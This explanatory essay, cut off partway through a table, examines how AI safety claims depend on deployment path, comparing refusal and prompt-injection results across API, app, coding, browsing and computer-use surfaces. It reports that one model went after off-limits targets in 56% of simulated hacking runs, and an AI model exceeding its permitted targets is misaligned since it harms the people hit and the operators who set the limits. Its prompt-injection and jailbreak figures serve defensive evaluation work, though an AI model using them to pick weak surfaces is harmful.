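# Scoping AI Safety Claims to the Deployment Paths They Cover

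## What is a safety claim about, and what is a deployment path?

A safety claim is a public statement that an AI system has some safety property, for example that it refuses harmful requests at a given rate. Companies make such claims in technical reports, on product pages and in sales material. A claim's scope is the set of systems, uses and conditions for which someone asserts it and the evidence holds. Scope is hard to pin down in AI because people usually reach a model through a phone app, a coding tool, another company's website or a copy on their own machine, rather than directly. A deployment path is the whole route a request takes to a model and back, and the same model can have very different protections on different paths.

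### Model and system

A model, in the narrow sense, is a large file of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training and which determine how an input turns into an output. A system is the weights plus everything around them, including the app, the standing instructions, the filters, the account rules and the staff who investigate abuse. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common comparison in which the model is an engine and the system is the car. The comparison only partly fits safety, because some safeguards are in the model itself. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the weights store the results of that training.

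Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as two products. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, they are the same model, except that Fable adds classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as dangerous and harmless. A claim about how the model behaves without classifiers therefore covers both products, but a claim about what harmful material reaches the user may be true of Fable and false of Mythos.

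### History: model cards and system cards

The documents that carry most safety claims began as descriptions of models alone. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each model, giving its version, intended uses, out-of-scope uses and test results for different groups of people. The format suited models with one job, such as the paper's two worked examples, a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. It has no dedicated place for safety evaluations, partly because it predates general-purpose AI, according to *EvalCards* (2025). In February 2022, Meta proposed the system card. Its *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) pointed out that similar image classifiers might flag harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, so a card for the model alone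 leaves out what the system does. The technical proposal, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Procope, Cheema and colleagues), called for a diagram of the components, details of each, and a walkthrough with an example input. Meta's pilot described how Instagram ranks its feed.

OpenAI then used the name "system card" for a different kind of document. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) mainly reports dangers and the measures against them, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring. It excludes image input and custom fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data). OpenAI covered image input later that year in its *GPTV System Card*. For two models it released for download, OpenAI used the older name, "model card". The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI chose this name because other people would build and maintain the systems around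 the models.

### The safeguards a request meets

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm, inside the model or around it. A well-protected path has six kinds, which apply to a request in roughly the order below. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released that September.

1. Account checks settle who is asking and what they may ask for. OpenAI gives vetted security and biology researchers wider access, and applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts that it rates as higher risk.
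2. An input filter reads the request. For Astra, a fast classifier decides whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity, and passes it on for closer checking if so.
3. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a product or developer places before the user's messages. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer app, made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system prompt. (An API is the interface through which developers' software calls a model directly.)
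4. The model's own training shapes the answer, including whether it refuses.
5. An output filter checks the answer. On Astra a second model compares flagged responses with a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones.
6. Later monitoring looks for patterns across many requests and can end in a restricted or banned account.

The order is only approximate. OpenAI also runs classifiers on Astra's internal activity while the model is writing, and these can pause an answer halfway through. Monitoring of the model's tool use runs while the model works, so some harm can happen before the monitoring interrupts it.

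A test can also start partway through this sequence. OpenAI ran its main benchmark of difficult conversations on Astra without the system-level safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. This is worth measuring, but the result describes only step 4.

Who controls each of the six steps depends on the deployment path. In the table, "developer" means the company that trained the model and "customer" means the business that builds a product on it.

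| Safeguard | Consumer app | Developer API | Third-party cloud | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer | Developer checks the customer; customer checks its users | Cloud company checks the customer; customer checks its users | Whoever runs the model |
| Input filter | Developer | Developer, plus anything the customer adds | Depends on the cloud service and its settings | Whoever runs the model |
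| System prompt | Developer | Customer | Customer | Whoever runs the model |
| Model's training | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer at release; anyone can then retrain |
| Output filter | Developer | Developer, plus anything the customer adds | Depends on the cloud service and its settings | Whoever runs the model |
| Later monitoring | Developer | Developer and customer | Depends on who may see the traffic | Whoever runs the model |

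The cloud column is the least settled. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists Microsoft Azure and AWS Bedrock alongside ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API as ways to get the model. A buyer can learn from this that the model is the same, but not whose filters are running or who reviews the logs.

### The four parts of a path

A description of a deployment path needs to state the surface, endpoint, modality and configuration, so "via the API" and "in ChatGPT" are too coarse.

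The surface is the product through which someone reaches the model. It can determine what happens after a safeguard fires. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the company's monitor for unauthorised model actions pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue, while on the API the task stops.

The endpoint is the address that software calls, and one API can have several. The same monitor does not run on OpenAI's Chat Completions endpoint, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. It does run on the newer Responses endpoint, but if a customer's requests there have no lasting link to one another, the monitor can raise alerts but cannot join the requests into one history or pause the conversation. So within OpenAI's API, the same model has three levels of protection against the same kind of failure.

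Modality is the kind of input or output: text, images, audio, video, or actions taken through tools. A model that refuses a typed request may respond differently when part of the request is in an image, so OpenAI tests combinations of text and images separately.

Configuration covers the remaining settings, namely the model version, the system prompt, the reasoning setting, the filters with their thresholds, and how long the provider keeps data. Data retention affects safety work as well as privacy. For example, OpenAI cannot always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation, because it honours its agreements to keep no data.

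### One request on four paths

In a hypothetical case, someone writes late at night that they have lost their job and that their family would be better off without them, and asks how many of the painkillers in the cupboard would be too many.

Suppose they write this in ChatGPT, running on Astra. OpenAI holds the account and may predict that the user is under 18, in which case stricter rules on self-harm apply. OpenAI also has a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations, so an alarming message last week can affect how this one is interpreted. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes updates that help ChatGPT calm such conversations and direct people to crisis services. The two-stage filter for biology and cybersecurity probably contributes nothing, since the message concerns neither. Protection depends mostly on the model's training and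 on the information ChatGPT has about the user.

Now the person types the same words into the help window of a small budgeting app, whose maker calls Astra through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's direct customer is the app maker, so OpenAI can tie behaviour to the individual only if the app maker sends a safety identifier, an optional field that marks which end user is writing. The system prompt is whatever the app maker wrote, perhaps four lines about household spending. The model's training still applies, and may well be enough, but any fix that the model's developer made in its own app's system prompt is missing. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at handling talk of suicide and self-harm, and that it had largely dealt with this by updating claude.ai's system prompt. An app maker that calls those models with its own system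 prompt does not get that fix.

If the budgeting app buys Astra through a cloud company instead, the user sees no difference, but a third company is now involved. The cloud company handles billing and may offer its own filters. The app maker may not have switched those filters on, and they may not cover self-harm. Someone at any of the three companies could notice that a user is in danger, but whether anyone is responsible for doing so depends on the companies' contracts.

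The last path needs another model, since Astra's weights are not public. Say the person runs gpt-oss-20b on a laptop. There is no account, no later monitoring, and no filter unless they installed one. The only protection left is the model's safety training, which a previous owner of the file may have removed through further training. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it accepted that it could not add protections or withdraw access afterwards. OpenAI also offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that sort text according to a written policy, but the host has to write the policy and run the models.

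Counting safeguards is a poor way to rank the four paths. Filters miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes deliberately setting classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A blunt refusal could be the wrong answer for a person in distress. The next section examines the evidence on how much measured safety differs between paths.

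### The parts of a claim

A safety claim has six parts: the object, the property, the conditions, the threat considered, the evidence and the date. A figure OpenAI published for Astra shows why each is needed. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.

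- The object is the model alone. OpenAI attacked it directly, without the classifiers that protect it in production.
- The property is refusing to give unsafe help with cyberattacks. It does not extend to, say, resisting hidden instructions on a web page.
- The conditions are a fixed set of prompts and the settings in force during the test.
- The threat is an attacker who reuses known kinds of jailbreak. Attacker models wrote the prompts after instructions to break earlier OpenAI models.
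- The evidence is a success rate with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%.
- The date is September 2026.

OpenAI built the prompts to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was expected, as the company noted. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes Astra's 91.5% more informative.

The object of a safety claim is easy to get wrong because one name can cover several things. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested pre-release versions of Astra, including one that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, as well as two configurations with safeguards. A score for "Astra" could be for any of them. In Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, the formal term for the exact thing tested is the "target of evaluation."

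The threat matters just as much. If a model resists each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it resists *n* attempts in a row with probability *pⁿ*, which is about 37% for *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100. A model that resists 99% of attacks can therefore still usually fail against someone who tries a hundred times. Real attackers also learn from each failure, so assuming independence probably overstates the model's resistance. OpenAI ran a separate test for this, in which attackers adapt over several turns and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt.

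The date matters because developers keep adjusting safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change after which biology questions sent users to a less capable model about 85% less often. By mid-August, measurements of Fable 5's biology refusals from July no longer described the deployed system.

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) gives a similar list that includes the comparator (what the result is better or worse than) and the remaining uncertainty. This section treats both as part of the evidence. Samadi also asks whether a result dates from before or after the developer applied its safeguards, which is part of stating the object.

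### False claims, overclaims and over-reading

Suppose a developer tests its model through its API, in English text, with no system prompt, and publishes a refusal rate of 95% on a named set of harmful requests.

If the true rate under exactly those conditions was 80%, the claim is false, even if nobody lied. For example, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, less than three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A claim can also be false because the testers missed a weakness under the conditions they tested. The remedy is a better test or a correction.

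Even if the 95% figure is right for what was tested, the developer overclaims by putting "refuses 95% of harmful requests" on the page for its voice app, which the evidence doesn't cover. The voice app might be just as safe, or safer, but the developer hasn't shown that and must either test the app or narrow the claim.

A reader can also extend a true claim too far. Suppose the developer publishes the result with every condition attached, and a hospital then buys the model through a cloud company, uses it to read scanned letters and quotes the 95% to its board. Samadi describes one way this happens. When a document features only the results with safeguards on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from the system around it. Readers can also extend a bad result too far. In simulations of a hacking benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of runs with production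 safeguards off, and OpenAI warned against taking that as its behaviour in ordinary use.

When an announcement gives a number but the conditions appear elsewhere, overclaiming is hard to distinguish from over-reading. *Path to Astra* presented the 91.5% as a fact about the model layer, and the system card, which stated that production safeguards were off, followed two days later. The missing condition probably made the product look weaker than it is. When a missing condition makes a product look stronger, blaming the reader is much less convincing.

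## How much does measured safety differ from path to path?

The most direct way to measure the difference is to send the same prompts to the same model along two paths and grade the answers by the same rules. Anthropic has done this for several of its 2026 models, comparing the model called through the API with no system prompt to the model as claude.ai serves it, with a near-final version of the app's system prompt. The main test uses single messages in seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian) across 16 areas of the company's usage policy. Anthropic reports two scores. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests where the answer did not help with the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects that the model declined.

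The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026). The numbers after ± are margins of error in percentage points.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 99.53% ± 0.08 | 0% | 0.34% ± 0.06 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% ± 0.16 | 98.54% ± 0.14 | 0.09% ± 0.02 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |
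| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% ± 0.15 | 99.20% ± 0.07 | 0.59% ± 0.05 | 1.54% ± 0.10 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% ± 0.21 | 99.54% ± 0.07 | 0.01% ± 0.01 | 0.59% ± 0.08 |

Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful requests through the API and 0.47% in the app. The gap is less than five percentage points, but failures were about eleven times as common on the API. At the limits of both margins of error, that ratio could be as low as eight or as high as sixteen. The ratio is about 2.5 for Opus 5, 4 for Sonnet 5 and 7 for Fable 5. Because it varies so much among one company's models, a buyer can't apply a standard correction to a score from one path to get the other.

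The ranking changes as well. Fable 5.1 has the worst API score in the table but is nearly tied with Fable 5 for the best score in the app. Going by this test alone, Opus 5 is a better choice than Fable 5.1 for a product that calls the bare API, but a worse one for a product that has claude.ai's instructions.

Many of the failures are fairly mild. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly, and counted many answers that discouraged drug use as failures. More lenient grading would probably lower the API's failure rate more than the app's, because the claude.ai system prompt already prevents much of this behaviour.

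The app's extra caution also leads it to refuse more acceptable requests. The claude.ai configuration of Fable 5.1 produced 486 fewer failures than the API per 10,000 harmful requests, but 34 more refusals per 10,000 acceptable ones. So if acceptable requests on these subjects outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1, the app's configuration causes more wrong refusals than it prevents harmful answers. For Opus 5, the break-even ratio is about 6 to 1. One harmful answer may matter far more than one needless refusal, but quoting only the first pair of columns leaves out the added refusals.

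### Longer conversations

Anthropic also tests multi-turn conversations, which produce much larger gaps. Its policy experts write a persona, aims and tactics for a user played by another Claude model. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The next table combines results from the Fable 5.1 card and Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

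| Conversation topic | Opus 5, API | Opus 5, claude.ai | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 69% ± 9 | 90% ± 9 | 60% ± 14 | 94% ± 7 |
| Child safety | 86% ± 4 | 99% ± 2 | 84% ± 6 | 100% |
| Election integrity | 91% ± 4 | 91% ± 5 | 90% ± 5 | 88% ± 6 |

On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 mishandled about three conversations in ten through the API and one in ten in the app. The margins of error are wide, but the ranges for conversations handled properly (60% to 78% through the API and 81% to 99% in the app) do not overlap. On child safety, its failure rate was 14% through the API and 1% in the app.

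Testing only single messages would have revealed almost none of this. Opus 5's harmless response rate for single messages about suicide and self-harm was 99.28% on the API and 100% in the app. A company could truthfully publish the 99% figure while its model mishandled nearly a third of longer conversations on the same subject. Length alone may not explain the drop, because the two scores use different standards. Behaving appropriately throughout a conversation is harder than giving one harmless answer.

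The failures here are often subtle. In the self-harm conversations, Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or agreed with a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic found such statements only in answers that also discouraged self-harm and pointed the user to other people for support, but it still considers them undesirable. Before launch, it added language to the claude.ai system prompt to steer the model away from calling self-harm effective, which solved part of the problem. It encourages API developers to add comparable protections.

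The elections row is the exception, because neither model did better in the app. Fable 5.1 scored two points lower there, well within the margin of error. One likely explanation is that a system prompt helps most where someone has written instructions for a known weakness. Another is that both models already handled these conversations fairly well without help. The test therefore supports the claim that the app is safer than the API for only some subjects.

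### What the paired results leave open

Anthropic ran both sets of tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time classifiers and later monitoring. The results therefore compare two configurations of the model with most of the surrounding system switched off, and outsiders cannot tell from them how much harmful material reaches users on either path.

The real gap could be much smaller than the measured one if a classifier catches most of the API's extra failures. Anthropic says its layered safeguards helped offset Fable 5.1's weaker areas on the API, but gives no combined figure. The benefit probably depends on the subject. Fable's extra classifiers cover biology and cybersecurity, so there is little reason to expect them to catch a poorly judged reply to someone in distress. The measured gap may therefore be close to the real one for self-harm but far from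 it for biological weapons.

It is also unknown how API customers' own system prompts affect the results. Neither column covers the budgeting app in the previous section, because its maker wrote its own instructions. The API figure is best treated as a baseline for developers to improve on.

Some of the difference between 69% and 90% for Opus 5 could come from the reasoning setting instead of the system prompt. Opus 5 can answer API requests with or without "thinking", which is extended reasoning before the answer, and Anthropic averaged the two settings for its API score. In claude.ai, Opus 5 always thinks. Fable 5.1 thinks on both paths, which makes its comparison cleaner, and its gap on self-harm conversations is larger. That suggests the system prompt causes most of the difference, although the two models may respond to it differently.

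### The same app two months apart

The July and September cards both give a claude.ai score for Fable 5, the older model. Its harmless response rate rose from 98.51% in July to 99.54% in September. Its failure rate therefore fell by about two thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%, after Anthropic had already released the model.

Anthropic attributes differences from earlier cards to routine updates of its evaluations. That may be right, but the rest of the table hardly changed. Fable 5's API score is 96.94% in both cards, and the claude.ai scores of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are also unchanged. Fable 5's over-refusal rate in the app rose from 0.49% to 0.59%. Either a more cautious system prompt or a new test run with different settings would produce this combination of changes, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

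The change between the July and September figures, whatever its cause, is large enough to alter the conclusions. Fable 5's failures were about twice as common on the API as in the app in July, and nearly seven times as common in September. In the app, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were level in July, but Fable 5 was a full point ahead by September. A claim like "98.51% on claude.ai" therefore has to specify the model, the version of the test and the version of the app's settings.

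These results also predate newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports a single-message harmless rate slightly below that of Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1, so the model with the elevenfold gap is no longer the newest of its line.

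### Wrapping the model in other software

Many products add a scaffold as well as a system prompt. A scaffold is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools, or splits its task into pieces. Developers mostly run standard safety tests on the model alone, so it matters whether the scores still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question among those discussed here, with 60,112 scored evaluations of six leading models in their February 2026 API versions. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning steps and actions. The multi-agent scaffold combines several calls to the model. Map-reduce divides a question among "worker" calls, and a final "reducer" call assembles their answers. The four benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness,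 needless refusal of safe requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras registered the plan in advance and treated any average effect within two percentage points in either direction as equivalent to no effect.

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold passed that test, each lowering the average safety score by 0.8 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or roughly one additional bad answer for every 14 questions.

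The map-reduce drop occurred because many of the benchmark questions are multiple choice, and the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it split a question up. The workers answered an open-ended question, so the reducer had to convert their replies into one of the options. In a sample of 150 inputs to the splitting step, 75 contained option markers, but no more than five did at any one worker position. The drop is therefore partly a measurement flaw, but a real product that splits up tasks could lose a safety-relevant detail from a user's request in the same way.

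This led Gringras to run a follow-up experiment of 4,400 evaluations, which gave five models the same items as both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Scores in the open-ended format were 4.8 points higher on the bias benchmark, 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, and 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test included for comparison. A scaffold that passed the whole question to every worker made almost no difference within either format. In multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 answers were acceptable with the scaffold and 772 without it. In the open-ended format, the counts were 837 with it and 843 without it.

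A program extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The format gap therefore includes any difference between the two graders, and Gringras does not interpret it as a change in how safe the models are. Grading refusals with a simple keyword search would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

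### Averages that hide opposite changes

The average effects hide large changes in individual models' scores. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. Averaging only these two models would give a gain of one point, and a reader might conclude that map-reduce was harmless.

Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in results each factor explains. The choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1% and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%. A share this small can still reflect a drop that most people would want to know about, in this case about seven points in one condition out of four. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25. If each condition has equal weight, the four average results (no change, two drops of 0.8 points and one of 7.3) have a variance of about 0.0009, or about 0.35% of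 that maximum. The share is higher when most answers are safe, because the total variance is then smaller.

The benchmark's share is also less surprising than it sounds, because a hard test and an easy test will always produce different scores. The sycophancy test is hard, with only 33.8% of direct answers counting as non-sycophantic. Differences in difficulty are a good reason to distrust a single overall safety number, but a weaker reason to distrust a comparison of two paths on one fixed test. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single overall number at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to support a decision about release.

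The study gives mixed support for testing each path separately. Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions under map-reduce, which is strong evidence for separate tests because no general rule about map-reduce would have predicted both results. But two common scaffolds changed the average very little, and changing the question format often had a larger effect than changing the path. Comparing paths therefore only works if the test stays the same. A company that tests its API with multiple-choice questions and its agent with open-ended tasks could easily find a 10-point gap that has nothing to do with either product.

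The results are also limited evidence about dangerous requests. All four benchmarks measure everyday qualities such as bias and truthfulness, where scores are far from perfect. A two-point equivalence margin is sensible there but much too wide for a system like Fable 5.1 in claude.ai, which failed on 0.47% of harmful requests. If that rate rose by two points, the system would fail about five times as often and still count as equivalent.

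Other studies have found that scaffolds matter more. In earlier work that Gringras cites, Yin and colleagues found that agent design affected safety on 750 physical-world tasks more than the choice of model did. Rosser and Foerster used an automated search for safer multi-agent designs and reported a 79.4% improvement. The 0.5% result covers only three scaffolds and four benchmarks. It also needs replication because, as Gringras acknowledges, Opus 4.6 was both the main model used to build the testing software and one of the six models tested.

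### Coding, computer use and browsing

Agents that read files, emails or web pages are exposed to prompt injection, a risk mostly absent from plain chat. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will obey them as if they came from its user. Anthropic measured how often such attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 on three kinds of surface, with and without extra safeguards.

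| Surface | Test | Successful attempts without extra safeguards | Successful attempts with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser use | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.64% | 0% |

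In the coding and computer-use tests, the extra safeguards were probes, which inspect outside material before the model acts on it. The browser test used Anthropic's "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

The table's rows come from different tests, so they don't reliably show which surface is most exposed, even though coding appears by far the most exposed and computer use the least. For the coding and computer-use tests, the security company Gray Swan ran automated attackers that it had optimised against the same scenarios used in the tests. These conditions are much harsher than most real attackers can create. For the browser test, Anthropic reused attacks from earlier testing against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, on the newer models.

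Computer use was the weakest surface on a separate benchmark, though it was the strongest on the previous one. Gray Swan built this benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers, using 1,804 attacks that people had submitted in public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in other tool use. Both benchmarks' results may be correct for the attackers they used, but neither supports a general claim that one surface is safer.

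With the probes on, 12.80% of attempts by the stronger coding attacker succeeded, but repeated attempts produced at least one success in 36 of the 40 scenarios. For browser use, no attacks succeeded in 110 independent scenarios, but the true rate may not be zero. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit at about 3 divided by 110, or 2.7% of scenarios.

The zero figure applies to a product that people can use. The browser test's 2.64% comes from a comparison in which Anthropic switched off the probes, which Claude Cowork always runs. That figure is useful for learning about the model but irrelevant to a Cowork customer.

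### Which model answered?

A fallback model also complicates the coding results. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's products can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and attacks on those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

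The published 9.26% for Fable 5.1 is thus almost entirely a result about Opus 4.8. When the stronger attacker was used, every successful attack was again against the fallback model, and Fable 5.1 resisted on all 2,826 requests it answered. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted on the other requests, because the classifier had sorted them first and those that reached Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist.

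This is still the right thing to measure for a customer, whose files are equally exposed whichever model reads them. But a safeguard against one danger can increase another. The classifier exists to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for cyberattacks, and in these scenarios it did so by handing the work to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic found a milder effect in its tests of general conduct. Fable 5.1 with fallbacks scored slightly worse than the model alone because the fallback models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused. On the benchmark built from competition entries, fallback made practically no difference.

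Comparisons between companies have a similar weakness. For that benchmark, Gray Swan tested Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested rival models through their public endpoints, which may have had such safeguards. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against the best rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. If the rivals did have extra protection, these figures compare a Claude model alone with a rival model plus safeguards, and they understate the Claude model's own lead.

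### Harmful requests to agents

Sometimes the person instructing an agent is the one with bad intentions. Anthropic tests this separately by giving its models malicious tasks in Claude Code, its coding tool, and in computer use. The Claude Code test has 61 prompts, each run ten times. The computer use test has 112 tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Both tests were run with the production safeguards off.

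Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious coding requests and 93.75% of the computer-use tasks. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, refused 90.3% and 85.71%. A buyer comparing the two models would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which is safer, depending on which test they read. The two sets of tasks differ, so the results can't show that either model is more careful when using a computer than when writing code.

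Chat results are also a poor guide to how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent. On the standard conversational tests, Anthropic found it broadly comparable to Opus 5. In Anthropic's agent tests, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model evaluated. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, so the most likely explanation is a general readiness to help that did not show up in ordinary chat tests.

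### The reasoning setting

Even with the model, surface and attacker fixed, one setting can change the result considerably. In the computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking on and 3.57% with it off, or roughly 5 and 100 successes in 2,800 attempts. Against the stronger coding attacker, Sonnet 5 was also safer with thinking, with attacks succeeding 19.47% of the time compared with 40.30% without it. Opus 5 was slightly less safe with thinking on that test, at 90.93% compared with 84.94%. Turning on reasoning, like turning on a scaffold, therefore doesn't always improve safety.

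This setting is also easy to get wrong. Anthropic disclosed that some Claude 5 results labeled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking. The API's default had changed so that leaving the setting blank turned thinking on, and Gray Swan's professional testers, who were working closely with Anthropic, had left it blank. The September card gives corrected figures. A customer who leaves the setting blank could make the same mistake without finding out.

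### Text, speech and images

An early published comparison showed little difference in measured safety between text and speech. For its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI converted existing text tests into speech and checked the model's answers. The model avoided unsafe output in 95% of text cases and 93% of audio cases, and avoided needless refusals in 81% of text cases and 82% of audio cases.

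That result has a narrow scope. Reading a written prompt aloud in synthetic speech changes only the input from text to audio, and leaves out much of what makes real speech different, such as emotion, background noise, interruptions and a caller who sounds about ten years old. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so its score is useful as an example of how to run the comparison but is weak evidence about voice products on sale today.

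Images can add information that a text prompt lacks, so there may be no equivalent text test. In Anthropic's review of conversations about disordered eating, Fable 5.1 was more willing than its predecessor to comment on users' health based on body shape or size when they shared pictures of their bodies. The two models had performed comparably on text questions. The claude.ai system prompt reduced the behaviour, so the weakness shows mainly when someone sends a picture and the product lacks suitable instructions. A test that varied only the modality, or only the surface, could miss it.

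This finding came from expert reviewers reading transcripts and has no rate attached, so it shows that a difference exists but not how common it is. The computer-use results above have precise rates, and the model in those tests works from a graphical interface instead of plain text. But the tasks and available actions also differ from those in the coding tests, so the gap can't be attributed to the images alone.

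### The same weights on different hosts

Several companies may offer an open-weight model under the same name, but each host makes its own technical choices. It may store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation), which saves memory and changes some outputs. It may also format conversations differently, set other defaults or add filters. Customers who see only the answers cannot easily detect these differences, because language models normally give varying answers to the same prompt.

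Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a statistical check for this problem in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester collects several answers to each of a set of prompts from the host, and several more from a trusted copy of the weights, and then asks whether both batches could plausibly come from the same source. The method uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

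*x* and *x′* are answers from the host, *y* and *y′* are answers from the trusted copy, *k* is a score for how similar two pieces of text are, and E means the average. If the host runs the same model in the same way, its answers resemble the trusted copy's as much as answers from the same source resemble each other, and the total is near zero. If the host has changed something, its answers resemble the trusted copy's less, and the total rises. With an average of only ten answers per prompt, the best simple version of the test typically detected a range of deliberate alterations about 77% of the time.

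The researchers applied the test in the summer of 2024 to 31 endpoints from commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's released weights, though the services advertised the models under Meta's names.

A host can fail an equality test without being less safe. It would fail if it added a good filter, or if its quantisation changed a few word choices but left refusals alone. The test also covers only the prompts the tester chose, so a host could pass by matching the original on encyclopedia passages and still respond differently to requests about weapons. To learn about safety, a tester would need to include prompts that call for refusals, or run the safety benchmark on each host.

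A later check compared how reliably different hosts' copies of a model call tools. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, noticed marked differences between hosts' copies and began publishing the comparison in 2025 as the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. Reliable tool calling is mainly a capability, but it affects safety in agents. If a host's copy garbles the call that asks a person for approval, or the one that stops a task, the safeguard fails even if the original model behaved well in testing. This check and the Llama audit give good reason to repeat safety tests on each host. Neither measured how often a host's copy refuses harmful requests, so they don't provide an estimate of how much the results would differ between hosts.

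## What do model cards and system cards say about their scope?

A buyer who wants to know which deployment path produced a safety result usually has to look it up in the developer's card. How easy it is to find varies by developer, and often from chapter to chapter. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promises to state in each section which configuration it tested. The card is over 200 pages long and covers most of what a reader would need.

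| Item | What the Fable 5.1 card gives |
|---|---|
| Model version | The final snapshot, unless a section notes otherwise |
| Surface | API and claude.ai for conversations; coding, computer use and browsing for agents |
| System prompt | None on the API; a near-final version of the production prompt on claude.ai |
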